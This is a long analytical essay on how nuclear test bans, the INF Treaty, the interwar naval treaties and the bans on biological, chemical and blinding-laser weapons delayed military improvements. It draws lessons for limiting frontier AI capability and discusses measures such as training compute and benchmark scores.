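A modern thermonuclear warhead has two stages. In the first, called the primary, chemical explosives crush a hollow plutonium core until it sustains a chain reaction. A small amount of hydrogen gas in the core fuses and releases extra neutrons, which "boost" the reaction. Energy from the primary then compresses and ignites the secondary, which produces most of the explosive power. Engineers can check the chemical explosives, electronics and casing separately, but only a nuclear explosion fully reproduces the temperatures and pressures at which boosting and ignition happen. A small error there can reduce the yield to a fraction of what the designers intended. The United States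 learned this when tests after its voluntary pause from 1958 to 1961 revealed serious faults in several types of warhead that had entered service without enough testing.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did little to limit this step. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, largely because radioactive strontium from the tests was turning up in children's milk. Designers moved their tests underground, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute calculates that 54 per cent of all American tests between 1945 and 1980 took place after the treaty. McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that the treaty could increase American superiority because the United States was better at testing underground.

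The treaty did stop some work. Neither superpower could still explode weapons at high altitude to study the effect on radars and communications, and a blast like the Soviet Union's 50-megaton test of 1961 was too large to contain underground, though neither military had much use for a bomb of that size. The treaty hindered newcomers more, because it made it much harder for any country that signed to develop a first weapon. Cameron argues that containing West Germany was a large part of its purpose. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

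The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Designers worked around the limit by testing a weapon's primary stage at full strength and its secondary stage at reduced power. At the end of the 1980s, the United States fielded a new submarine warhead with an estimated yield about three times the limit.

The threshold was also hard to check. Everyone could detect a large explosion, but they had to estimate its yield from the strength of the seismic waves. Those waves lose less energy in the old, hard rock under the main Soviet test site than in the rock of Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada overestimates the yield of Soviet explosions. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles by specialists, reports that the treaty was still stuck in the Senate in the Reagan years amid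 arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty took effect two years later.

### The comprehensive ban and its substitutes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 replaced the threshold with a ban on every nuclear explosion, which the negotiators understood as anything that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. 188 states have signed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and 179 have ratified it, according to Kommersant. The treaty has not entered into force, because all 44 states that had nuclear reactors or research programmes at the time must ratify it first. Nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

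In the meantime, voluntary moratoria take the place of the treaty. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, recalls that France and China strained the negotiations by announcing that they needed more tests before stopping. Both therefore stopped only after they had finished the tests they cared about most, and this timing closely resembles that of the American MIRV proposal of 1970. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested from 2006 to 2017.

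In the 1990s, the United States replaced test explosions with a programme called stockpile stewardship. Each year its laboratories take apart a few warheads of every type and check them for ageing. They photograph imploding mock primaries with powerful X-ray machines and study fusion with a giant laser in California. In subcritical experiments, explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The test ban does not prohibit these experiments, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges (Updated)*. Supercomputer models combine the results, and scientists check the models against the records of more than a thousand past explosions.

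Stewardship works well for warheads close to a tested design. It has kept the American stockpile in service for more than thirty years and allowed engineers to replace fuzes, electronics and ageing parts. It gives much less assurance about a primary with an unfamiliar shape or a new way of boosting, and the United States has not fielded a warhead with such a primary since it stopped testing. Small secret tests would provide some of the missing assurance. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarises a 2012 report by the US National Academies on what designers could learn from tests of different sizes.

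| Yield of the test | What designers could learn |
|---|---|
| Barely above the start of a chain reaction | Safety; some questions about computer models; whether some simple, unboosted designs work |
| Under 100 tons of TNT | Safety; how to build low-yield, unboosted weapons |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | How to improve the implosion; whether some new implosion designs and compact weapons work |

Testing a fully boosted primary generally requires a yield of kilotons, and testing a secondary requires more. A state that cheated on a test ban but kept its tests below one kiloton would therefore learn most about simple weapons, which the five recognised nuclear states mastered long ago.

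The comprehensive ban and the moratoria have partly succeeded in delaying improvements to nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by non-governmental groups, credits them with impeding new and more advanced warhead designs. That seems right for nuclear components. But demand for new designs had also fallen sharply with the end of the Cold War, and much of the effort moved to accuracy and fuzes, which engineers can improve without nuclear tests.

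India offers clearer evidence of delay. Its government announced in 1998 that it had successfully tested a thermonuclear device, but foreign seismologists doubted the yield. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped run the tests, said the device had underperformed and India needed more tests. India has not held any, and nearly three decades after the announcement, outsiders still can't be sure that its most powerful design works.

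The burden of the ban thus falls unevenly. China conducted 45 tests before it stopped, while the United States conducted more than a thousand, and American weapon simulations are better partly because they draw on more test data. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists think renewed American testing would backfire, since other countries would follow and could catch up. These specialists are defending a limit on quality because it preserves their own country's lead. The ban may also constrain countries less over time, especially the leader. As simulation improves, laboratories can move further from a tested design with the same confidence and have less need for explosive tests.

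### Has testing resumed?

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) found the order hard to interpret because Trump had addressed it to the Department of War, which doesn't test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy tests them constantly, but without nuclear explosions. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions either.

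In February 2026 US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for others with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing. There is little evidence for or against the accusation. Liang reports that the test-ban treaty's monitoring network detected two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, said that it can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more and that these events were far smaller, too small to identify with confidence. The Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR found a signal that could fit an explosion or an earthquake.

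DiNanno alleged that China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. According to the National Academies report, the largest reduction on record, in a salt dome, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70, while hard rock of the kind at China's test site would allow a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion in such rock would look like one of 8 to 15 tons. Some specialists think the network could detect even that at a known test site, where it can compare the signal with recordings of past explosions. The treaty also provides for short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but only once it is in force.

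On 30 September 2026 the American nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to recognise decoupled tests (NNSA, 2026). The following week, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. As of 9 October no state was openly violating the ban, according to the Arms Control Association, and nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations, which also cover Russia. In mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian diplomat, still spoke of a return to testing as a possibility, telling RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, that Moscow would respond if others resumed.

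The moratorium has therefore held for large explosions for decades, but whether countries have conducted very small ones remains in dispute. Seismometers around the world would detect a test that could prove a new thermonuclear warhead. Below a few hundred tons, countries begin to rely on trust that others are complying, and accusations of tests at these yields have multiplied.

### The INF Treaty

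The INF Treaty went further than any test ban because it required both superpowers to destroy weapons they had built and wanted. The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, in 1976. NATO replied in 1979 with a plan to put American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe while offering talks. Gottemoeller explains that these weapons gave leaders almost no time to react, because the ballistic missiles were fast and the cruise missiles flew below radar. Once the American missiles were in place, Soviet leaders faced a possible strike on Moscow without warning, which she credits with bringing them to an agreement.

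The treaty that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987 abolished all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The treaty also banned production and flight tests, so neither side could keep an improved version ready for when the treaty ended.

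The total ban was easier to verify than a numerical limit because finding a single missile would prove a violation. Under a limit of 400, an inspector who found one would also have to know how many others existed. The treaty gave inspectors access that the Soviet Union had always refused. They confirmed the initial counts, watched missiles being crushed, burned or blown up, and could visit declared bases at short notice. They also monitored what left certain factories. The plant at Votkinsk in Russia had assembled the SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a similar first stage, so American inspectors lived there for thirteen years and checked what came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Utah. The right to monitor the plants ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missile was eliminated, although the ban had no end date.

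The treaty allowed the same weapons on ships and aircraft. The United States kept its sea-launched Tomahawk, which was closely related to the ground-launched missile it was destroying, and the Soviet Union had similar weapons for submarines and bombers. In October 2015 Russian ships in the Caspian Sea hit targets in Syria about 1,500 kilometres away, a range the treaty banned for missiles launched from land. Intercontinental missiles could also reach targets in Europe. The treaty did remove fast ballistic missiles close to an enemy capital and large numbers of launchers that could hide on land. The substitutes could not fully replace these, but they could still reach many of the same targets.

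China never joined the treaty, and its arsenal shows that there was real demand for these missiles. Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. China's absence from the treaty also gave the United States a reason to leave.

The immediate cause of the collapse was a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, and Gottemoeller, then at the State Department, raised the matter with her counterparts more than twenty times. Russia denied any breach and, as the Arms Control Association recounts, made its own accusations about American armed drones, target missiles and a missile-defence launcher in Europe that could also fire cruise missiles. The exemption for ships and aircraft seems to have helped Russia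 hide what it was doing, because the treaty allowed flight tests of sea- and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. In 2018 the American director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said Russia had first flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from such a launcher, and had then flown the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. Neither flight proved a violation by itself, so the Americans had to show that the two missiles were the same.

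The United States formally withdrew from the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it fired a ground-launched Tomahawk that flew more than 500 kilometres. In November 2024 Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with the Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile with a range that the treaty had banned.

### Limits on steps that outsiders can see

The American ground-launched missile appeared sixteen days after the INF Treaty's limits ended, so the treaty had been holding back a missile that American engineers already knew how to build. The sea-based interceptor took eighteen years to appear after the ABM Treaty's limits ended, so for most of its life that treaty banned something nobody could yet do well. The INF Treaty's weakness was that it let the navy keep improving almost the same missile, which is why the army could move so fast once the limits ended.

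None of these agreements was meant to stop research. American physicists studied lasers throughout the ABM Treaty's life, and weapons laboratories understand nuclear explosions better now than they did when they stopped testing. The rules that lasted covered activities that could be observed outside the laboratory, such as missile flights that radar could follow, explosions that shook the ground, and the building of radars too large to hide. When a rule depended on how a technology was classified, as in the argument over Agreed Statement D, or on a quantity that outsiders could only estimate, as with the 150-kiloton threshold, the parties spent years disputing what the rule meant or whether someone had broken it.

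Detecting violations did not guarantee compliance. American intelligence detected the 9M729's flights, but the treaty still collapsed because neither diplomacy nor the threat of withdrawal persuaded Russia to give up the missile. At Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet Union backed down only after six years, under a leader who wanted better relations. Detection did give the other side time to respond before the forbidden weapon was ready or numerous.

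Governments also agreed to give up these steps partly because they lost little by doing so. The nuclear states stopped testing when their designs were mature, and the United States limited missile defences that had little support in its own Senate. Limiting an observable step still requires a willingness to stop, and the limit loses value if developers find a way to do without that step. Militaries still cannot rely on a missile design that has never been flown, but each generation of supercomputers gives them a little more confidence in warheads they have never exploded. For limits on AI, it therefore matters how long developers will need the step a rule covers, as well as whether anyone outside the company can observe it.

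## Limits on quality outside the nuclear field: warships, poisons, germs and lasers

Fifty years before the ABM Treaty, the five strongest navies agreed to limit the size of battleships and their guns. This is the closest any arms agreement has come to a numerical ceiling on capability among incumbents, because it covered the weapon the leading powers valued most while several of them were building better ones. Later treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers instead prohibited a whole kind of weapon, or its use, including versions not yet invented.

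### The ceiling on battleships

Guns, armour and engines are heavy, so a more powerful battleship generally had to be bigger. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, between the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, therefore used weight as its main measure of power. It limited each capital ship (a battleship, or a faster and usually less armoured battlecruiser) to 35,000 tons and its guns to a 16-inch bore (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, ibiblio). It also capped total capital-ship tonnage at 525,000 each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

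The treaty also imposed a building "holiday", which barred its signatories from starting capital ships for ten years from November 1921, apart from a few listed exceptions, including two new ships for Britain. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons to an existing capital ship to protect it from aircraft and submarines, but the three largest navies could not give it bigger guns or thicker side armour. The London treaty of 1930 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) extended the holiday to the end of 1936. Another London treaty (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*) replaced the expiring limits in 1936, but only the United States, Britain and France signed it at first.

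| Largest permitted new ship | 1922 | 1930 | 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | No new ships until 1937, with exceptions for France and Italy | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns (16-inch if Japan or Italy stayed out) |
| Aircraft carrier | 27,000 tons, 8-inch guns | Same, but carriers under 10,000 tons now count | 23,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| Cruiser | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns, in any number | Same size, with national totals | 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
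| Submarine | No limit | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns, with a few exceptions | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns |

In 1922 the navies cancelled ships that would have exceeded the ceiling. The United States had begun six battleships of 43,200 tons. Britain had ordered four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons and was designing battleships with 18-inch guns. Japan also planned ships with 18-inch guns and hoped to finish them by about 1927. After Britain started its two permitted ships in December 1922, none of the three largest navies began another battleship until 1 January 1937, the day after the holiday ended, when Britain laid down two. The first battleship with 18-inch guns, Japan's *Yamato*, entered service in December 1941. If Japan would otherwise have had such a ship in 1927, the delay was about fourteen years.

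That probably overstates the treaty's effect, because money was short. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that arms control mostly confirms what governments have already decided. He cites Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who admitted that Japan could not build its planned fleet and was glad of the chance to scrap it. Britain was cutting its naval budget, assuming it would not fight a major war for ten years. But Costlow also quotes Japanese naval officials who expected a much more intense building race if the conference failed. Some of the cancelled ships were already being built, so the treaty very likely caused several years of the delay.

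### Better ships within the limits

Part of the effort went into cruisers. The upper limit for them came from a large British type, the Hawkins class, and this limit soon became the standard for new "treaty cruisers", according to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018). Most earlier cruisers had been much smaller. Costlow cites the historian Stephen Roskill's view that the conference ensured a substantial increase in cruisers' size and armament. He also cites Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, who found that Japan intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships.

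The treaty helped aircraft carriers more directly. It let each country turn two unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, and the U.S. Navy observes that this encouraged countries to convert ships rather than scrap them. The United States converted the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* at about 36,000 tons each, and justified the excess by the 3,000-ton allowance for protecting existing ships. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which both took part in the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. The treaties limited carriers but not their aircraft, which developed over the same years from fabric-covered biplanes into fast metal monoplanes. By 1942 carrier aircraft could sink a battleship from far beyond the range of its guns.

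The treaties contributed to this change by giving navies reasons to invest in carriers, though aircraft would have improved anyway. Article XIX of the Washington treaty barred new American fortifications in the western Pacific. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, Edward Eberle, the head of the US Navy, recommended in 1925 making up for the missing bases with more carrier aviation and longer-range submarines, along with modernised battleships and large cruisers.

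Engineers also got more out of each ton, much as algorithmic progress in AI gets more capability out of each unit of compute. Lighter, more powerful engines and welded hulls freed weight for speed and armour. Britain's *Nelson*, completed in 1927, carried nine 16-inch guns at 23 knots. The American *South Dakota*, designed to the same 35,000-ton limit and completed in 1942, carried nine 16-inch guns at more than 27 knots and had better protection.

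Navies also improved their old ships. Before 1922, they had routinely updated their battleships' weapons and propulsion, as Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* explains, and the treaty restricted this only in part. It did not limit engines, so Japan rebuilt its four oldest battlecruisers with new machinery that took them to 30 knots, faster than when they were new. Several navies changed their gun mountings so that the barrels could point higher, which increased the guns' range.

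### Cheating on weight

The treaties did not provide for inspections. Each government told the others a ship's weight and main dimensions. The treaties defined weight as "standard displacement", which included crew, weapons and ammunition but excluded fuel and reserve water for the boilers. An outsider could photograph a ship and estimate its length but could not weigh it.

Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers are probably the best-known abuse. By the early 1930s Japan had no room left in its allowance for cruisers with 8-inch guns, so it announced ships of 8,500 tons with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. The design was too light for what it carried, and trials damaged the first ship's hull. After the navy strengthened them, the ships weighed about 11,000 tons. The navy had also created an overhang by designing the turrets to be replaceable, and in 1939 and 1940, with the treaties gone, it fitted 8-inch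 guns.

Italy's new battleships of the late 1930s and Germany's *Bismarck* each weighed about 41,000 tons, although their governments declared 35,000. Germany had accepted that limit in a separate agreement with Britain. The extra 17 per cent or so was a useful advantage, but the ships were still well short of the 48,000-ton ships Britain had ordered in 1921. Naval Gazing (2019) acknowledges extensive cheating but considers it unfair to call the treaties ineffective. The figures support that view for battleships.

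Some designers legally avoided the limits by keeping ships outside the treaty categories. The 1922 definition of a carrier excluded ships under 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons. The 1930 treaty closed this gap by counting carriers of any displacement, and Japan then made the ship bigger. The 1930 treaty also exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan packed so many weapons into torpedo boats below that limit that one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934, killing most of its crew.

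### The escalator clause and Japan's exit

A limit that binds only some powers is hard to keep if an outsider can exceed it, so the two London treaties contained escalator clauses. The 1930 version allowed a member to build more cruisers, destroyers or submarines if an outsider's programme threatened its security, and the other members could then increase theirs in proportion. The 1936 version dealt with quality, so if an outsider ordered an oversized ship, a member could announce its intention to exceed the limits too and do so after three months of consultation.

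By then Japan was the important outsider. Many Japanese officers had resented the Washington ratio, which gave their navy 60 per cent of the American tonnage in capital ships, and wanted at least 70 per cent. The 1930 treaty gave Japan nearly 70 per cent in smaller warships overall but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. The prime minister who had pushed it through, Hamaguchi Osachi, was shot weeks later and eventually died of his wounds. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. The accompanying message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, named the end of the ratio system as a basic aim. The Japanese delegation demanded parity, did not get it, and left the London conference on 15 January 1936.

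The resulting treaty limited only the size and armament of individual ships, with no ratios or national totals, and required members to announce their designs at least four months before starting work. Japan still refused to join. The State Department learned that Britain planned to appeal to Tokyo to accept at least the 14-inch gun limit, but Japan would not, and the limit went back up to 16 inches. Status was therefore only part of the problem. A navy that expects to have fewer ships has a strong reason to want better ones, and Japanese planners hoped that the United States would not match the *Yamato*, because a ship that size could not pass through the Panama Canal. Waiting for Japan's answer put Britain at a disadvantage, because it had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships to avoid a delay, while the United States could still switch its own to 16-inch.

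Japan also refused to say what it was building. In March 1938 the American secretary of state told his embassy in London that Washington wanted to use the escalator clause, though he admitted that nobody had fully convincing evidence of an oversized ship (Hull, 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). His main argument was Japan's silence. According to State Department records, France could not confirm the suspicion either and worried about having to build larger ships itself. On 30 June the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Britain had wanted a lower figure and promised to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, according to the record of the British Parliament (Hansard, 1938). The suspicion was correct. The *Yamato*, under construction since November 1937, weighed more than 60,000 tons, far above even the new limit. Britain gave up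 the remaining limits when war began in September 1939.

Historians still argue over whether the treaties did more good than harm. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) calls the building holiday a fiction, because competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines. That is fair for naval competition as a whole, but the gap in battleship building was real. Costlow makes a more serious charge, that the treaties and the hope of further ones discouraged Britain and the United States from rearming and so tempted Japan to attack. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, blamed Congress, the president and the public for the lack of ships, with some justification, since the United States did not even build up to the permitted totals. In the treaties' favour, Burns reports President Herbert Hoover's estimate that the 1930 agreement saved the United States $1 billion. Eric Edelman,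 in a brief for CSBA, an American defence research group, attributes both the early success and the collapse mainly to politics. The limits lasted while the three main naval powers could tolerate each other's position in Asia, and a better definition of tonnage would not have preserved them.

### A ban without inspectors: biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification. Because the rule depends on purpose, it covers organisms that nobody has yet engineered. It also leaves many cases unclear, since a laboratory testing a vaccine may need the same dangerous microbe as one building a weapon, and the text does not mention research.

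The convention has no inspection body. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto. Western governments accepted this partly because they had already decided to give up the weapons. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, when the United States had a working arsenal. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from germ weapons and should not pioneer a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. The United States thus stopped improving its own germ weapons partly to limit their spread.

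Soviet leaders drew a different conclusion, and in 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, they approved a secret programme to develop new biological weapons. They soon set up Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian pharmaceutical work. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. According to scientists who later defected, it worked on antibiotic-resistant plague and prepared smallpox for use in weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

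The convention did not delay the Soviet Union, the incumbent that wanted biological weapons most. It may even have helped the Soviets, because the United States, their main rival, had stopped its own programme. Historians disagree about Soviet motives, particularly about how many officials sincerely believed that the Americans were cheating too. The convention's effect on other states is also uncertain. Few are known to have had biological weapons programmes since the 1990s, which could reflect the ban, the associated stigma or a lack of interest. Negotiators worked on an inspection system for years, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching cheats.

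### Inspections and a rule about purpose: chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, has the inspectors that the biological treaty lacks. Its central rule, the general purpose criterion, treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine is legal for purifying water, for example, but counts as a chemical weapon in a bomb. A country therefore cannot legally get around the ban by inventing a new poison.

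Inspectors cannot observe a purpose, so the convention also lists, in three schedules, chemicals that members must declare. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no civilian use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. Members may make these only in tiny amounts for work such as medical research and testing protective equipment. The other two schedules cover chemicals with more industrial uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared factories and laboratories, including private ones. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, though none ever has.

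Inspectors also watched members destroy their existing stocks. Members had declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it held by Russia and the United States. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last sarin rocket in July 2023, more than ten years after the final deadline. Inspectors have not confirmed the destruction of so large an arsenal under any other treaty.

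The Chemical Weapons Convention's weak point was new agents. From the 1970s, Soviet chemists developed a family of nerve agents now known as Novichoks. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the programme, helped to reveal it in 1992, a few months before the convention opened for signature, but the negotiators did not put the agents on its lists. The general purpose criterion banned them as weapons from the start. But inspectors check declared sites and listed chemicals, so a small laboratory working on unlisted ones could easily escape their attention. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Members added these agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, the first expansion of the lists.

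The convention also permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, which let states develop drugs that knock people out. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Members declared in 2021 that spraying such drugs was inconsistent with the law-enforcement exemption.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well among the leading powers for large-scale warfare. They have given up stockpiles that took decades to build and would take years to replace. The convention has done much less to stop a state from improving the chemical weapons it needs in small quantities for an assassination. It also failed to stop Syria, which joined in 2013, from continuing to use chemical weapons, but Syria was a weaker state using old technology.

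### A ban before deployment: blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies had lasers that could damage a soldier's eyes from more than a kilometre away. A Chinese company advertised one, the ZM-87, at arms fairs in 1995, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser for use against enemy optical equipment. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned for a ban for years, and in October 1995 governments adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. It took effect in 1998, and China, Russia and the United States have joined.

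The protocol is narrow. It prohibits using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. It does not prohibit lasers that dazzle people temporarily, or those that blind someone by accident, for example while aimed at a gunsight or a camera. It does not forbid research or production, and there are no inspections.

Development moved to these permitted uses. American troops in Iraq used dazzling lasers to warn drivers approaching checkpoints, and several countries now have lasers powerful enough to burn through a drone. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding a Philippine crew with a green laser. Whether a laser dazzles or blinds depends on power, distance and exposure time, so an army could probably make a blinding weapon quickly. But no army is known to have used lasers to blind enemy soldiers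 on a large scale. The Pentagon changed its policy shortly before governments adopted the protocol and then cancelled the rifle-mounted laser, which is decent evidence that the campaign stopped something that was about to happen.

### How far low military value explains the bans

Sceptics say that governments ban only the weapons they can do without, and much of this record supports that view. Gas drifts with the wind and does little to troops in protective suits. Disease takes days to disable anyone and can spread to the attacker's own side. A soldier close enough to blind an enemy with a laser can usually shoot him instead.

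Low military value does not fully explain these limits, though. The United States resumed production of chemical weapons in 1987, ten years before the convention took effect, and the Soviet Union would not have employed tens of thousands of people on a weapon it considered useless. Low value also doesn't explain the naval treaties, since most admirals in 1922 still regarded battleships as the decisive weapon at sea.

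The military strength a country would keep after giving up a weapon seems to have mattered more. The United States could renounce germ weapons and nerve gas because its nuclear weapons would still deter attack. Britain and Japan could accept smaller battleships because their main rivals were giving up the same thing, and because they feared losing a race against American shipyards. Frontier AI developers have no fallback comparable to nuclear weapons, so they are closer to the position of Britain and Japan and would need assurance that their rivals were bound by the same limit.

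Among the non-nuclear cases, historians disagree most about the naval treaties and about Soviet motives under the Biological Weapons Convention. In the nuclear field, they mainly dispute how much the ABM Treaty prevented.

| Agreement | What it limited | How outsiders could check | Where improvement went | How long it lasted | Why it ended | Verdict by the test of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
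| Naval treaties | Size and guns of warships; new battleships | Declared figures; no inspections | Heavy cruisers, carrier aircraft, engines, rebuilt ships | 1922 to 1936; weaker limits until 1939 | Japan left; war began | Delayed battleships by up to 14 years, with large substitution (disputed) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Developing or holding germ weapons | No inspections | Secret Soviet laboratories | Since 1975 | Still in force | Failed with the Soviet Union; effect elsewhere uncertain (disputed) |
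| Chemical Weapons Convention | Developing, holding or using poisons as weapons | Declarations and inspections | Unlisted agents in small amounts; incapacitating drugs | Since 1997 | Still in force | Worked for large arsenals; weak against small secret programmes |
| Blinding laser protocol | Use and transfer of lasers designed to blind | No inspections; injuries would be evidence | Dazzlers, lasers against sensors and drones | Since 1998 | Still in force | Probably a small success; demand was modest |
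| SALT agreements | Missile launchers; later, warheads per missile | Satellites, radar, intercepted test signals | Multiple warheads, accuracy | 1972 to 1986, partly without legal force | The United States stopped observing them | Little or no delay to multiple warheads; some restraint on warheads per missile |
| ABM Treaty | Number, type and location of missile defences | Satellites; observation of field tests | Laboratory research; defences against shorter-range missiles | 1972 to 2002 | The United States withdrew | Delayed some defences by years (disputed) |
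| Partial and threshold test bans | Where states could test, then how powerful tests could be | Seismometers, air sampling | Underground tests; tests at reduced power | Since 1963 and 1990 | Still in force | Little delay for existing nuclear states |
| Comprehensive test ban and moratoria | All nuclear explosions | Seismometers and other sensors | Simulation, accuracy, fuzes | Since the 1990s for the five recognised nuclear states | The moratoria continue; the treaty is not in force | Delayed new warhead designs, most for states with few past tests |
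| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and factories | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft | 1987 to 2019 | Russian violation, American withdrawal | Removed a wanted weapon for decades, with partial substitution |

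## How a gain in AI capability can be measured

The naval treaties used a battleship's weight as a stand-in for its power. A limit on the quality of AI models needs a similar measure of capability. The measure must change as models become more capable, or developers could keep improving them and still comply. It should also be comparable across companies, hard to falsify and, ideally, available before a dangerous model exists. The main candidates are training compute, effective compute, combined test scores and pretraining loss, which OpenAI and Anthropic debated in public in late 2026.

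### Compute and effective compute

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts. Fifty thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and do useful work 40 per cent of the time, perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Outsiders can roughly check this figure because chips can be counted and a large data centre's electricity use is hard to hide.

Compute has the same flaw as tonnage, though, because better engineering gets more out of each unit. A researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, made this point under the name Tenobrus in a comment that appears in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency, so Tenobrus thought even an imperfect measure of results would be a better guide than compute alone.

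Effective compute is meant to correct for efficiency. To estimate the correction, researchers train models with an old method and a new one and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same result. Deciding what counts as the same result requires some other measure of capability. The estimate can also vary, because a method may save a lot of compute on programming and little on translation, or help large models more than small ones. Only the developer knows its own methods, so a regulator would have to trust the company's estimate or see its most valuable secrets.

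### Many tests on one scale

Tests measure what a model can do, but a test cannot distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one once both score near its maximum. The best model scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, when researchers published it in 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025, close to the practical maximum of about 93 per cent, since around 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors.

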